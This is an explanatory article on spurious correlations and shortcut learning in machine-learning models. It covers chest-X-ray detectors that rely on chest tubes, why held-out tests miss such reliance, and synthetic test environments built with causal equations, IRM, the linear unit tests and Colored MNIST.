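# Stress-testing models with synthetic environments whose spurious correlations are controlled

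## What a spurious correlation is and why an ordinary test score can hide it

A machine-learning model that predicts a label from an input, such as a disease from an X-ray, learns to use whatever features go with that label in its training examples. Some of those features predict the label in the data the developers collected, but in other data they don't predict it or they predict the opposite. Researchers call the link between such a feature and the label a "spurious correlation", and they call a model's reliance on that link "shortcut learning". Testers can check for this reliance before a model goes into use by building environments in which they control the strength and direction of the correlation, then measuring how much the model's performance changes as they vary it.

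Chest X-rays are a well-studied example. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube is easy to see on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained to detect the condition on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that the cases it missed often had no tube. The radiologist then marked whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a tube, and the team scored the network on each group separately.

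They measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Overall the network reached 0.87, which closely matched the published result. It reached 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a tube, but only 0.77 on those without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a tube, the easier cases dominated the overall figure. A detector is also less useful for patients with a tube, who have already been diagnosed and treated, than for untreated patients, whose collapsed lungs can kill them.

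The gap alone doesn't prove that the network was using the tube, because doctors may insert tubes mainly for large collapses, which are easier to see anyway. Two later results make that explanation hard to defend. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a model's confidence in a pneumothorax was higher whenever a tube was present, even in patients without one. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, sorted collapsed lungs by size and found tubes in 77% of the smallest quarter and 71% of the largest, so tubes were not more common in the easier cases in their data.

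Li and colleagues also tested eight foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. They kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on top. Among the smallest collapsed lungs, two of the resulting detectors caught about 96% of cases with a tube, but all eight did no better than guessing on cases without one. Retraining the whole network helped some of them and brought one, MedImageInsight, to 72%.

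### The terms, on one small table

An *environment* is one data distribution that training, test or deployment examples come from, such as the patients of one hospital or one setting of a simulator. A *core feature* is a feature whose relation to the label the tester assumes to hold in every environment under consideration. When the label is a collapsed lung, a core feature is the visible edge of the lung where it has come away from the chest wall. A *spurious feature*, or *cue*, such as the chest tube, predicts the label in some environments, but its relation to the label can weaken, vanish or reverse in others.

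The word "spurious" can mislead here. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) explains that in statistics it describes two variables that are related only by coincidence or through some outside variable. But the tube is there because of the disease, and in a hospital that X-rays patients after treatment, it is good evidence of a collapsed lung. That evidence depends on when the hospital takes the X-ray. In an emergency room where nobody has been treated yet, hardly any patients have tubes.

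Li and colleagues balanced their data so that half the images showed a collapsed lung, and their counts make a convenient example.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| **Collapsed lung** | 1,753 (aligned) | 626 (conflicting) |
| **No collapsed lung** | 266 (conflicting) | 2,113 (aligned) |

In an *aligned* example, the cue points to the correct label, as when a tube appears with a collapsed lung or neither is present. In a *conflicting* example, it points to the wrong label. The *agreement rate*, p, is the share of examples that are aligned, here 3,866 out of 4,758, or 81%. When both labels are equally common and the cue is present half the time, the correlation between cue and label is 2p − 1, so agreement rates of 10%, 50% and 90% give correlations of −0.8, 0 and +0.8. Tubes appear in 42% of these images instead of half, but the formula still gives the right correlation to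 two decimal places, +0.63. A *sign reversal* is a change of environment that takes the correlation from positive to negative, or back.

A rule based only on the tube, which reports a collapse whenever there is one, would be right on 81% of these images. If the agreement rate fell to 19%, so would the rule's accuracy.

### Why a held-out test cannot penalise the cue

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the data, train on four-fifths of it and score the model on the rest. This is an *in-distribution test*, because the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. It catches a model that has only memorised its training set, but it does not reveal reliance on a spurious cue, because a random split puts the same correlation in both the training and test sets. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors that relied on text length,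 makes this point about the standard 80/20 split. Cross-validation misses the problem too, because it only repeats the test over different splits, and a bigger sample from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same score.

A little arithmetic shows how bad this can get. Let A be a model's accuracy on aligned examples and C its accuracy on conflicting ones. Its overall accuracy is

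accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × C

Suppose p is 80%. One model relies heavily on the cue and gets 95% of aligned examples right but only 45% of conflicting ones, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45, or 85%. Another model ignores the cue and gets 84% of both kinds right. A developer choosing by held-out score picks the model that uses the shortcut. In an environment where p is 20%, that model's accuracy drops to 55%, while the other's stays at 84%. A test like this, on data from a different distribution, is called a *shifted test*.

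Using the cue can therefore raise a model's held-out score, and training also encourages its use. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error on the training data. Jiang and colleagues point out that this objective contains nothing about the cue, so a model can rely on it whenever doing so lowers the average error. They add that networks tend to learn simple features early, and a plastic tube is simpler to detect than the faint edge of a lung.

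The held-out data can still contain evidence of the problem. As long as p is below 100%, they include some conflicting examples, and a tester who can identify these can score them separately. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, did this with 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital, where radiologists had recorded tubes in 75% of the patients with one collapsed lung and 13% of the patients with none. One of their prototype detectors had an AUC of 0.726 on all of these patients. Measured against all the patients without a collapse, it scored 0.767 on collapsed lungs with tubes and 0.601 on those without. When the team kept only the aligned examples (collapsed lungs with tubes, patients with neither), the AUC reached as much as 0.856, depending on the size of the collapse. When they kept only the conflicting examples, the detector could no longer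 tell patients with a collapse from those without.

But somebody has to suspect the tube first and then label it, and ChestX-ray14 comes without tube labels. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, had a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 develop a pneumothorax detector from that dataset. Without guidance about tubes, the resulting model relied on them, and 40% of its false alarms fell on images with a tube, compared with the 16% the team would expect if tubes played no role. After a clinician who knew how hospitals treat collapsed lungs named the tube as a likely shortcut, the agent trained a separate tube detector to supply the missing labels and used them to rebalance the data and retrain the model. The share of false alarms on tube images fell to 19%. On patients without tubes, the AUC rose in all five test cohorts, for example from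 0.701 to 0.898 on images from Nagoya.

### Why more real datasets often do not settle the matter

The obvious response is to test the model on data from somewhere else, which is good practice and sometimes exposes a shortcut. But this has three difficulties, and the plainest is cost. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) note in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that collecting new datasets that differ in a chosen way can be prohibitively expensive, and in some cases impossible. A lender testing a loan-approval model, for instance, cannot ethically force customers to change their spending habits.

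Even when a second dataset exists, it usually differs from the first in many ways at once. Rueckel and colleagues ran CheXNet, a detector trained on ChestX-ray14, on their Munich images, and it did worse than in its original publication. The Munich patients were all lying on their backs and were sicker, many of the images were of poor quality, and a good number of patients without a collapsed lung had tubes. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, so a developer can tell from the drop that something went wrong, but not whether to worry about tubes, posture or image quality.

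The new dataset may contain the same cue, and this problem is the easiest to overlook. Doctors in most places treat a collapsed lung in much the same way, so chest tubes are common across datasets. They appear in 80% of cases in the ChestX-ray14 test set, in 75% in Munich, and in over 70% in another study that *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites. A detector that relies on tubes can therefore keep much of its score when it is moved from one of these hospitals to another.

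Language data show the same thing more systematically. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked question-answering models trained on one dataset, SQuAD, by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. It then ranked the same models by their scores on an ordinary held-out SQuAD test and on five other datasets that researchers commonly use as shifted tests. A rank correlation measured how well each of these rankings matched the shortcut ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. The correlation was 0.70 for the held-out test and somewhat higher, between 0.75 and 0.81, for three of the shifted datasets. It was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, so a developer looking for the most robust model would have done better to use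 the held-out test than either of these two.

Part of the explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts. When the team trained new models on each of the five, all of the models relied on some of the shortcuts known from SQuAD, and two relied on them about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD. But shared shortcuts can't fully explain the result, because TriviaQA produced one of those two models and was still the best of the five at exposing shortcuts in others. It's hard to tell in advance which new dataset will expose shortcuts well. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, found a related problem across popular benchmarks. Most show "accuracy on the line", where models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on the shifted test, which suggests that the shift leaves the harmful cues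 in place.

Training on the extra data instead of testing on it may not help either, because it can create a cue that was not there before. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray models on data from one hospital, then added data from a second and tested on both. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group of test examples, with groups defined here by disease label and hospital. The extra data lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of 108 settings, even though it made the training data more like the test data.

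The reason is that hospitals differ in how common a disease is. Pneumothorax appears in 9.25% of the images in one of the datasets and 0.31% in another, and networks can easily identify where an image came from. Once the two datasets are pooled, the hospital predicts the disease. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose on the examples that could be classified correctly by guessing from the hospital and fell on the rest, as expected if the model had started to use the hospital as a cue.

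### What a synthetic environment adds

In a synthetic environment the tester knows what changed, because the tester changed it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, for example, study models on data where a disease and an irrelevant attribute, such as the patient's sex, go together in training and then reverse that correlation at test time. If the agreement rate is the only thing that moves, from p₁ to p₂, the formula above gives

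drop in accuracy = (p₁ − p₂) × (A − C)

For the shortcut model in the earlier example, the agreement rate fell by 60 percentage points and the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy was 50 points, so accuracy fell by 30 points. For the model that ignored the cue, the gap was zero, so accuracy did not fall. We can then read a fall in the score as a measure of reliance on one particular cue, which was not possible with the Munich result for CheXNet. This interpretation is valid only if A and C stay fixed while p changes, and the tester has to defend that assumption.

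Testers can create such an environment in four main ways. First, they can write equations that generate the label, the core feature and the cue from scratch, and set the strength of the cue themselves. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, guides the choice of equations. Second, they can alter real data, such as by swapping the background behind a bird or adding an artificial mark to a medical scan. Third, they can use a simulator or a generative model to produce new inputs with any combination of label and cue they need. Fourth, they can reweight existing examples so that some combinations count for more. Subbaswamy and colleagues use this method to estimate how badly a diagnostic model could do if doctors changed how often they order a test while the patients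 stayed the same.

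## Defining test environments with equations and causal graphs

Equations give the tester the most control, because the tester specifies everything that goes into the data. A *structural equation* computes one variable from the variables that directly cause it, plus some random noise. It works in only one direction. For example, a collapsed lung leads a doctor to insert a chest tube, but removing the tube does not cure the lung. A *structural equation model* consists of one such equation for every variable.

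A *causal graph* has a dot for every variable in the equations and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop. The graph shows which variables influence which others but not how strongly, so many sets of equations can share one graph.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, analyse one of the smallest useful examples:

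core feature = N₀

label = core feature + N₁

cue = e × label + N₂

A test environment can be defined by three equations: core feature = N₀, label = core feature + N₁, and cue = e × label + N₂. N₀, N₁ and N₂ are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and the tester sets e for each environment. The causal graph is core feature → label → cue. Suppose a developer trains a model where e is 2. The linear rule with the smallest average squared error there is 0.2 × core feature + 0.4 × cue, and its error is 0.2. A rule that predicts the label from the core feature alone has an error of 1, so using the cue looks like a large improvement. If the tester then sets e to −2 and generates new data, the first rule's error rises to 5.96, while the second's stays at 1.

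Changing e is an *intervention*, which replaces one equation and leaves the rest alone. Researchers call an intervention *valid* if the average value of the label, given its direct causes, stays the same. Changing e is valid, but flipping the sign of the core feature in the second equation is not, because it changes the average label for any given value of the core feature.

The general recipe has four steps:

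1. Fix the equation that links the core features to the label, and use it in every environment.
2. Choose a parameter that governs how well the cue predicts the label, such as e or the agreement rate p.
3. Pick two or more values of that parameter and sample a training set at each.
4. Pick a value that no training environment had, often one that removes or reverses the correlation, and sample the test set.

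Step 3 requires at least two training environments because data from a single environment isn't enough to tell a cue from a core feature. Ordinary training pools the environments, but other methods compare them and look for relations that hold in all of them.

The parameter can also appear in equations other than the cue's. In a similar example that Yu and colleagues reproduce, the cue is always the label plus standard noise, and the environment sets the amount of noise in the other two equations. When that noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best rule gives the cue and the core feature equal weight. At 3, it gives the cue 90% of the weight, because the core feature now predicts the label badly while the cue still tracks the label closely. So a cue can become more or less useful even when its own equation stays the same.

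### Three ways a cue comes to correlate with a label

In the simplest case, **the label generates the cue**. Examples are the chest tube and the colour in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted according to their label.

The cue and the label can also have **a hidden common cause**, or *confounder*. In the pooled X-rays of Compton and colleagues, for instance, the hospital affected both the disease rate and how the images looked, neither of which caused the other.

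The last source is **selection**. An archive might keep a scan only if it is abnormal or comes from a new scanner. Every old-scanner image in the archive is then abnormal, so the old scanner's grainy look predicts disease perfectly there, even if the two are unrelated across all the scans the hospital took.

| Source | Causal graph |
|---|---|
| Label generates the cue | label → cue |
| Hidden common cause | label ← confounder → cue |
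| Selection | label → kept or not ← cue |

The source determines which equation a tester needs to change. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built a set of environments for each of the three sources and ran the same models through all of them. They used Amazon book reviews that readers had found helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and film descriptions labelled as thriller or romance. The equations governed only the cue, and the rest of the text was real.

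| Source | What the parameter measures | Training environments | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates the cue | Share of texts whose inserted word matches the label | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Hidden common cause | Chance that the inserted word contradicts the confounder | 0.01 and 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Selection | Share of aligned examples among those kept | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.00 |

For the label-generated cue, the team assigned each class a neutral word, such as "moon" and "sun" for the book reviews, and inserted it before every common function word ("the", "of", "in" and so on). They also corrupted 20% of the training labels so that the real text would not make the inserted word redundant.

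For the hidden common cause, they drew a confounder for each example, used it to overwrite some of the labels, and chose the inserted word to match the confounder instead of the label. They chose to vary the arrow from the confounder to the word, because varying the arrow from the confounder to the label would have changed how the label itself arises and left no stable rule for a model to find.

For selection, they used features the texts already had, rather than inserting new ones, and kept more of some combinations than others. For instance, training sets of film descriptions contained mostly long descriptions of romances and short descriptions of thrillers, while the shifted test set contained only short descriptions of romances and long descriptions of thrillers.

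### What the three sets of environments revealed

Grunenwald and colleagues compared ordinary training with *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a method from 2019 that uses the differences between training environments. Its aim is a model whose outputs are the best possible ones in every environment at once. In its practical form, IRMv1, training minimises

sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope of the error when all outputs are scaled up or down)²]

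The slope is zero when no rescaling of the outputs would lower the error in that environment. A model that uses only the inserted word should be mildly confident where the word predicts the label correctly 70% of the time, and very confident where it does so 90% of the time. No single level of confidence suits both environments, so the penalty is positive. A larger λ pushes the model harder towards features that are equally reliable in both.

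Both methods trained the same simple linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small language model that the team left unchanged. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Source | Texts | Ordinary, in-distribution | Ordinary, shifted | IRM, in-distribution | IRM, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates the cue | Books | 81.4 | 11.7 | 75.8 | 67.2 |
| | News | 81.0 | 41.7 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
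| | Films | 81.2 | 14.7 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | Books | 86.9 | 50.1 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| | News | 86.2 | 24.4 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| | Films | 74.0 | 62.2 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Books | 84.3 | 54.4 | 78.8 | 72.1 |
| | News | 92.6 | 75.6 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| | Films | 79.4 | 20.9 | 71.6 | 70.1 |

Ordinary training scored best on every in-distribution test but was outperformed on every shifted one. On the book reviews with a cue generated from the label, its accuracy fell to 11.7%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model was mostly relying on the inserted word.

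The shifted tests differed in severity, so IRM's larger average advantage with label-generated cues (51 points, against 22 for a hidden common cause and 25 for selection) is not good evidence that those cues are the most dangerous. In the hidden-cause test, the team scored the models on the original labels, before the confounder had overwritten any. If they drew the confounder for test examples as they did for training examples, the inserted word still pointed to the correct label in about a quarter of the two-class examples, whereas in the label-generated test it never did. The selection tests contain different texts from the training environments, and short romances may be harder to recognise in any case.

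The hidden-cause result is also less secure than it appears in the table. Before the main experiments, the team tried four values of λ at four levels of label noise. For the hidden common cause, ordinary training had higher shifted accuracy than IRM on all three datasets, at every noise level and every λ, although the team wrote in the accompanying text that IRM consistently did better. For the other two sources, the search results mostly agree with the main table. They also show how much the outcome depends on the quality of the core signal. With a label-generated cue in the book reviews, raising the label noise from 0 to 25% cut ordinary training's shifted accuracy from 41% to 6%, while IRM with λ at 100 stayed at about 67%.

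IRM needs environments that differ from one another. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the gap between the two training values and found that a small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue, and wider gaps tended to help more.

They then tried two cues with more meaning than "moon" and "sun". They resampled a collection of short biographies so that a person's gender matched the typical gender of the profession in 99% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, models trained the ordinary way identified the profession correctly 43% of the time, and models trained with IRM did so 79% of the time.

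The other cue was an actor's name in a film review, with Morgan Freeman associated with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. A misleading name lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model from 76% to 57%, but that of the IRM model with λ at 100 only from 72% to 67%. On positive reviews, the IRM model was 5 points more accurate with a misleading name than with no added name. The strong penalty had taught it to treat the name as weak evidence of the opposite sentiment instead of ignoring it.

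### Six linear unit tests

The text experiments still contain real language, whose core features nobody can write down. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) removes that uncertainty by generating all the data. It proposes six small problems that any method for avoiding spurious features should solve. They are modeled on unit tests in software engineering, which are small checks of a single function. By default, each problem has ten input features, five core and five spurious, and three environments with 10,000 training examples each.

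Their best-known problem imitates photographs of cows, which mostly stand on grass, and camels, which mostly stand on sand. An environment has two parameters, the agreement rate p and the share of cows s. For each example, the tester first draws an animal and a background with these probabilities:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | p × s | (1 − p) × s |
| **Camel** | (1 − p) × (1 − s) | p × (1 − s) |

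The features and the label then follow from three equations:

each core feature = 0.01 × (a + noise), where a is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel

each background feature = b + noise, where b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand

label = cow if the five core features add up to more than 0, otherwise camel

The three environments have agreement rates of 95%, 97% and 99%, with cows making up 30%, 50% and 70% of the animals. Since the label depends only on the core features, a model can reach zero error by using them. But the core features are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so the model needs very large weights to use them, which training by small steps is slow to reach. By using the background, the model can reach an error of only 1% to 5% almost immediately.

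To test whether a model ignores the background, Aubin and colleagues kept each environment's parameters and shuffled the background features at random among its examples, so that the background carried no information about the animal. If they had reversed the correlation instead, putting the cows on sand, a model that had learned to use the cue in reverse, as the IRM model did with the actors' names, would also have scored well. Shuffling also works without change for continuous features, which have no obvious opposite.

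In the other two basic problems, the core features do not fully determine the label. In one, the model predicts a number from its causes and effects, as in the example from Yu and colleagues, with noise levels that differ between environments. In the other, the core features separate two classes by a narrow margin, while the spurious features separate them by a much wider margin, but the tester draws a new direction for that separation in each environment.

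Each basic problem also has a "scrambled" version. The tester multiplies the ten features by the same random rotation in every environment, so each number the model receives mixes core and spurious features. In the unscrambled problems, a method can succeed by picking the right five columns and dropping the rest. Scrambling prevents this and makes the data more like images, where no single pixel is a core feature.

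Aubin and colleagues ran ordinary training, IRMv1 and two other methods that compare environments, AND-mask and IGA. AND-mask changes a weight only if most environments would push it in the same direction. IGA, Koyama and Yamaguchi's own method, penalises differences between the environments' gradients (the directions in which each would push the weights). They also trained an *oracle*, a model for which the spurious features are shuffled in training as well as in testing, so they don't help it predict. Its error is roughly the lowest achievable.

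Of the four methods, only IRMv1 and AND-mask came close to the oracle, and only on the number-prediction problem. On cows and camels, the oracle made no errors, while the methods got 40% to 50% of the test examples wrong. IRMv1's error rates in the three environments were 43%, 50% and 42%. A rule that uses only the background would have exactly these error rates on the shuffled data, so IRMv1 had apparently learned nothing about the animals.

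### Later results on the same tests

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and some turned out to depend on the default settings. Koyama and Yamaguchi ran the published code with more environments. With five, ordinary training made no errors on cows and camels, while IRM still got 46% wrong. With ten, ordinary training's error also fell to 6% on the narrow-margin problem and 3% on its scrambled version. AND-mask solved both problems when they were unscrambled but did no better, or barely better, than guessing when they were scrambled. *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery* (De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo, 2022) found that established methods could solve one of the problems with better tuning. It proposed a revised set of tests, on which AND-mask did best.

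The narrow-margin problem was close to unfair with only three environments. A method needs to notice that the spurious features behave differently across environments. But with five spurious features and three environments, some weighted combination of the five always separates the classes by the same amount in all three, because finding it means solving three equations with five unknowns. That combination looks just like a core feature. Ruling it out requires more environments than spurious features, here at least six. Aubin and colleagues saw this when they increased the number of environments, as IRMv1 and AND-mask approached the oracle at about six.

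*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) turned this reasoning into a method. The method averages the examples of one class in each environment. The core features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages can differ only in the directions of the spurious features. The method finds and removes those directions, then applies ordinary training to what is left. It matched the oracle on cows and camels with only a few environments, and on the narrow-margin problem with six or more, whether or not the problem was scrambled. A second version compares the spread of the features instead of their averages. It needed only two environments on an altered narrow-margin problem in which the spread also differed between environments.

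The cows and camels problem shows a different weakness in IRM. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) traces it to core features that completely determine the label. The paper reduces the problem to one core feature and one cue, each with two possible values. Any classifier that gives the core feature more weight than the cue then makes no mistakes in any training environment, so IRM doesn't force the cue's weight to zero, and adding environments doesn't help. These classifiers fail only if the cue later takes more extreme values than it did in training. A shuffled test would not detect this weakness, because shuffling only rearranges values that already occur. The paper proves that also penalizing the amount of information the model keeps about its input can fix the problem even when the cue leaves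 its training range, provided the core features stay within theirs.

### What full synthesis buys and what it costs

A tester who has written the equations knows which features are spurious and how well a perfect model would do. In the number-prediction problem, IRMv1's squared error rose from 0.20 in the first environment to 21.27 in the third. The oracle's error rose from 0.05 to 19.93, so nearly all of the increase came from noise that no model could have predicted. With real data there is usually no oracle, so a tester could easily mistake a harder environment for a model's reliance on spurious features.

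Synthesis also lets the tester vary things that are fixed in real data, such as how hard the core feature is to learn. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) generates data from two yes-or-no variables, A and B, where A influences B and the model has to predict A. A model uses the spurious correlation if it detects B instead. In some training examples, the researchers cut the arrow from A to B and set B independently. When a straight line could separate the classes, ordinary training avoided reliance on B until about 99% of the examples had the arrow intact. When the true boundary was more complicated, models relied on B more, but larger networks relied on it less than small ones. When the classes overlapped, so that no model could be perfect without B, larger networks were instead more likely to use it, especially if few examples had the arrow cut.

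The main drawback is that the results depend on details of the equations that their designer may have chosen without much thought. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) took a regression problem similar to the first unit test and changed only the typical size of the true coefficients. IRM beat ordinary training in all four settings they tried when the scale was 0.35, and lost in all four when it was 0.1. Neither scale is more realistic, so a benchmark that used only one of them would have shown a clear winner because of an arbitrary choice.

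The problems are also tiny, and a method can pass them because its assumptions match the equations. Wang and colleagues' method assumes that the spurious features shift the class averages or change their spread, which is how the unit tests generate them. They also tried it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, by replacing the last layer of an ordinarily trained network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 76% with the first version and to 82% with the second, but a network trained from the start to do well on its worst group reached 91% without the method.

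## Weakening, removing and reversing a correlation

When two labels are equally common and the cue has two equally common values, a tester can weaken the correlation by lowering the agreement rate p but keeping it above 50%, remove it by setting p to 50%, or reverse it by setting p below 50%. If the model stays fixed, its results on the three tests are related by simple arithmetic.

Recall that a model's overall accuracy is p × A + (1 − p) × C, where A is its accuracy on aligned examples and C its accuracy on conflicting ones. If the tester changes only the mix, and draws the examples of each kind in the same way as before, A and C stay the same. Rearranging the formula gives

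accuracy = C + p × (A − C)

This is a straight line when plotted against p, running from C at p = 0 to A at p = 1. Its slope, A − C, measures how much the model relies on the cue. The slope is positive if the model does better when the cue points to the correct label, and negative if it does worse. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use the more general fact that a model's average error on a mixture of two distributions is the average of its errors on each, weighted by their shares of the mixture. The line is therefore straight for any score that averages over single examples. It can be curved for the AUC, which compares pairs of examples.

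Two measurements determine the whole line. The tester can measure A and C directly on one test set, or measure overall accuracy at two agreement rates. For instance, a model that scores 80% at p = 0.9 and 60% at p = 0.5 has a slope of 20 / 0.4, or 50 points. The tester can therefore calculate that its accuracy at p = 0.1 is 40% without running that test.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known example of a reversed correlation comes from the paper that introduced IRM, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). It starts from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and builds each environment in three steps:

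1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Choose a colour that matches the flipped or unflipped label with probability p, using red for class 1 and green for class 0.

The two training environments have agreement rates of 90% and 80%, and the test environment has 10%. The core feature is the digit's shape. Because of the label noise in step 2, a model that recognises every digit perfectly is still right only 75% of the time. The noise doesn't limit how well colour can predict the label, because step 3 copies the colour from the label after the noise is added.

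If the two training environments are the same size, the pooled agreement rate is 85%. Every image then falls into one of four cases:

| Shape points to | Colour points to | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Correct label | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Correct label | Wrong label | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Wrong label | Correct label | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Wrong label | Wrong label | 3.75% | 22.5% |

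Shape and colour predict different labels for 32.5% of training images. Colour is right for about 65% of these, or 21.25% of all training images. The most accurate predictor on the training data therefore uses colour for every image and gets 85% right, compared with 75% for shape. More training data from the same two environments would not change this, because colour is more accurate than shape in both.

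The colour rule has an A of 100% and a C of 0%, so its accuracy equals p. A and C are both 75% for the shape rule, because the label noise affects aligned and conflicting images equally often.

| Agreement rate | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% |

The two lines cross at p = 75%, and the shortcut is the better strategy only above that point.

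Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on this task, ten times for each method, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The 87.4% is above 85%, the most any rule could be expected to score on fresh images, probably because the network had memorised some of the noisy labels. A line through its two scores would put A at about 101%, which is impossible, so a tester using the formula should take the in-distribution score from images the model has not trained on. IRM's scores give a slope of only about 5 points, but they depend heavily on tuning. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) chose models by their accuracy on data like the training data. With this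 selection method, IRM and ordinary training both scored 10% on the reversed test.

Later versions of the task change how much a model gains by using colour. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) uses training environments with agreement rates of 95% and 70%. Shape is the better rule in the 70% environment, but the pooled rate is 82.5%, so ordinary training still favours colour. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds three versions, in which the correlation comes from the label, a hidden common cause or selection. The label and selection versions both use the familiar agreement rates of 90%, 80% and 10%, but they reward colour differently because only the label version has label noise. A perfect shape rule is right on every image in the selection version, so the crossing point moves from 75% to 100% and the best predictor doesn't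 need colour.

### How far to move the correlation

From the pooled training rate of 85%, the colour rule loses 5 points if the tester weakens the correlation to 80%, 35 if the tester removes it, and 75 if the tester reverses it to 10%. At 80% the colour rule still beats the shape rule, so a tester who picked the higher score would pick the shortcut. At 50%, where the correlation is gone, the shape rule is 25 points ahead. Removal is therefore enough to catch a model that uses the colour rule, though reversal widens the gap.

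Reversal is more useful than removal when a model relies only slightly on the spurious correlation. For a model with an accuracy of around 75% and a slope of 10 points, removal lowers the score by 3.5 points and reversal lowers it by 7.5. With 1,000 images in each test, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 2 points, so the 3.5-point drop could easily be due to chance, while the 7.5-point drop probably isn't.

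If the tester knows the cue in every test image, it is more efficient to score aligned and conflicting images separately. A balanced test set suits this best. With 500 images of each kind, the standard error of A − C is about 2.7 points. In a reversed set of 1,000 images with p = 10%, only 100 are aligned, and the standard error rises to about 4.6 points. The reversed set therefore gives a less precise estimate of reliance, even though it produces the most striking overall score.

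*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used removal to compare 19 methods, training more than 85,000 models. In one of its datasets, shape and colour are correlated in the training images, but every combination is equally common in the test images. Removal also works when the features have more than two values, although the cue then no longer matches the correct label 50% of the time. With three shapes and three colours, each colour paired with one shape in training, colour matches the correct label in a third of the test images. Reversal is harder to define in that case, because a colour paired with hearts in training could be paired with either squares or ellipses in the test, and the tester has to choose.

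### Why a high score on reversed data is not enough

A model that uses the cue backwards, as IRM did with the actors' names, can also do well on a reversed test. On Colored MNIST, the rule "red means class 0" is right 90% of the time when p is 10%, a higher accuracy than any model that ignores colour can be expected to reach. Its accuracy falls to 50% when the tester removes the correlation, and to 15% on the pooled training distribution.

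Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, deliberately trained a model to follow the opposite of colour. Their training scheme pushed the errors in two training environments towards the same chosen value. This target was 0.5 for the first 100 passes through the data and 5,000 after that. A model can reach an error of 5,000 only by being confidently wrong. The model followed colour after 100 passes and the opposite of colour after 200.

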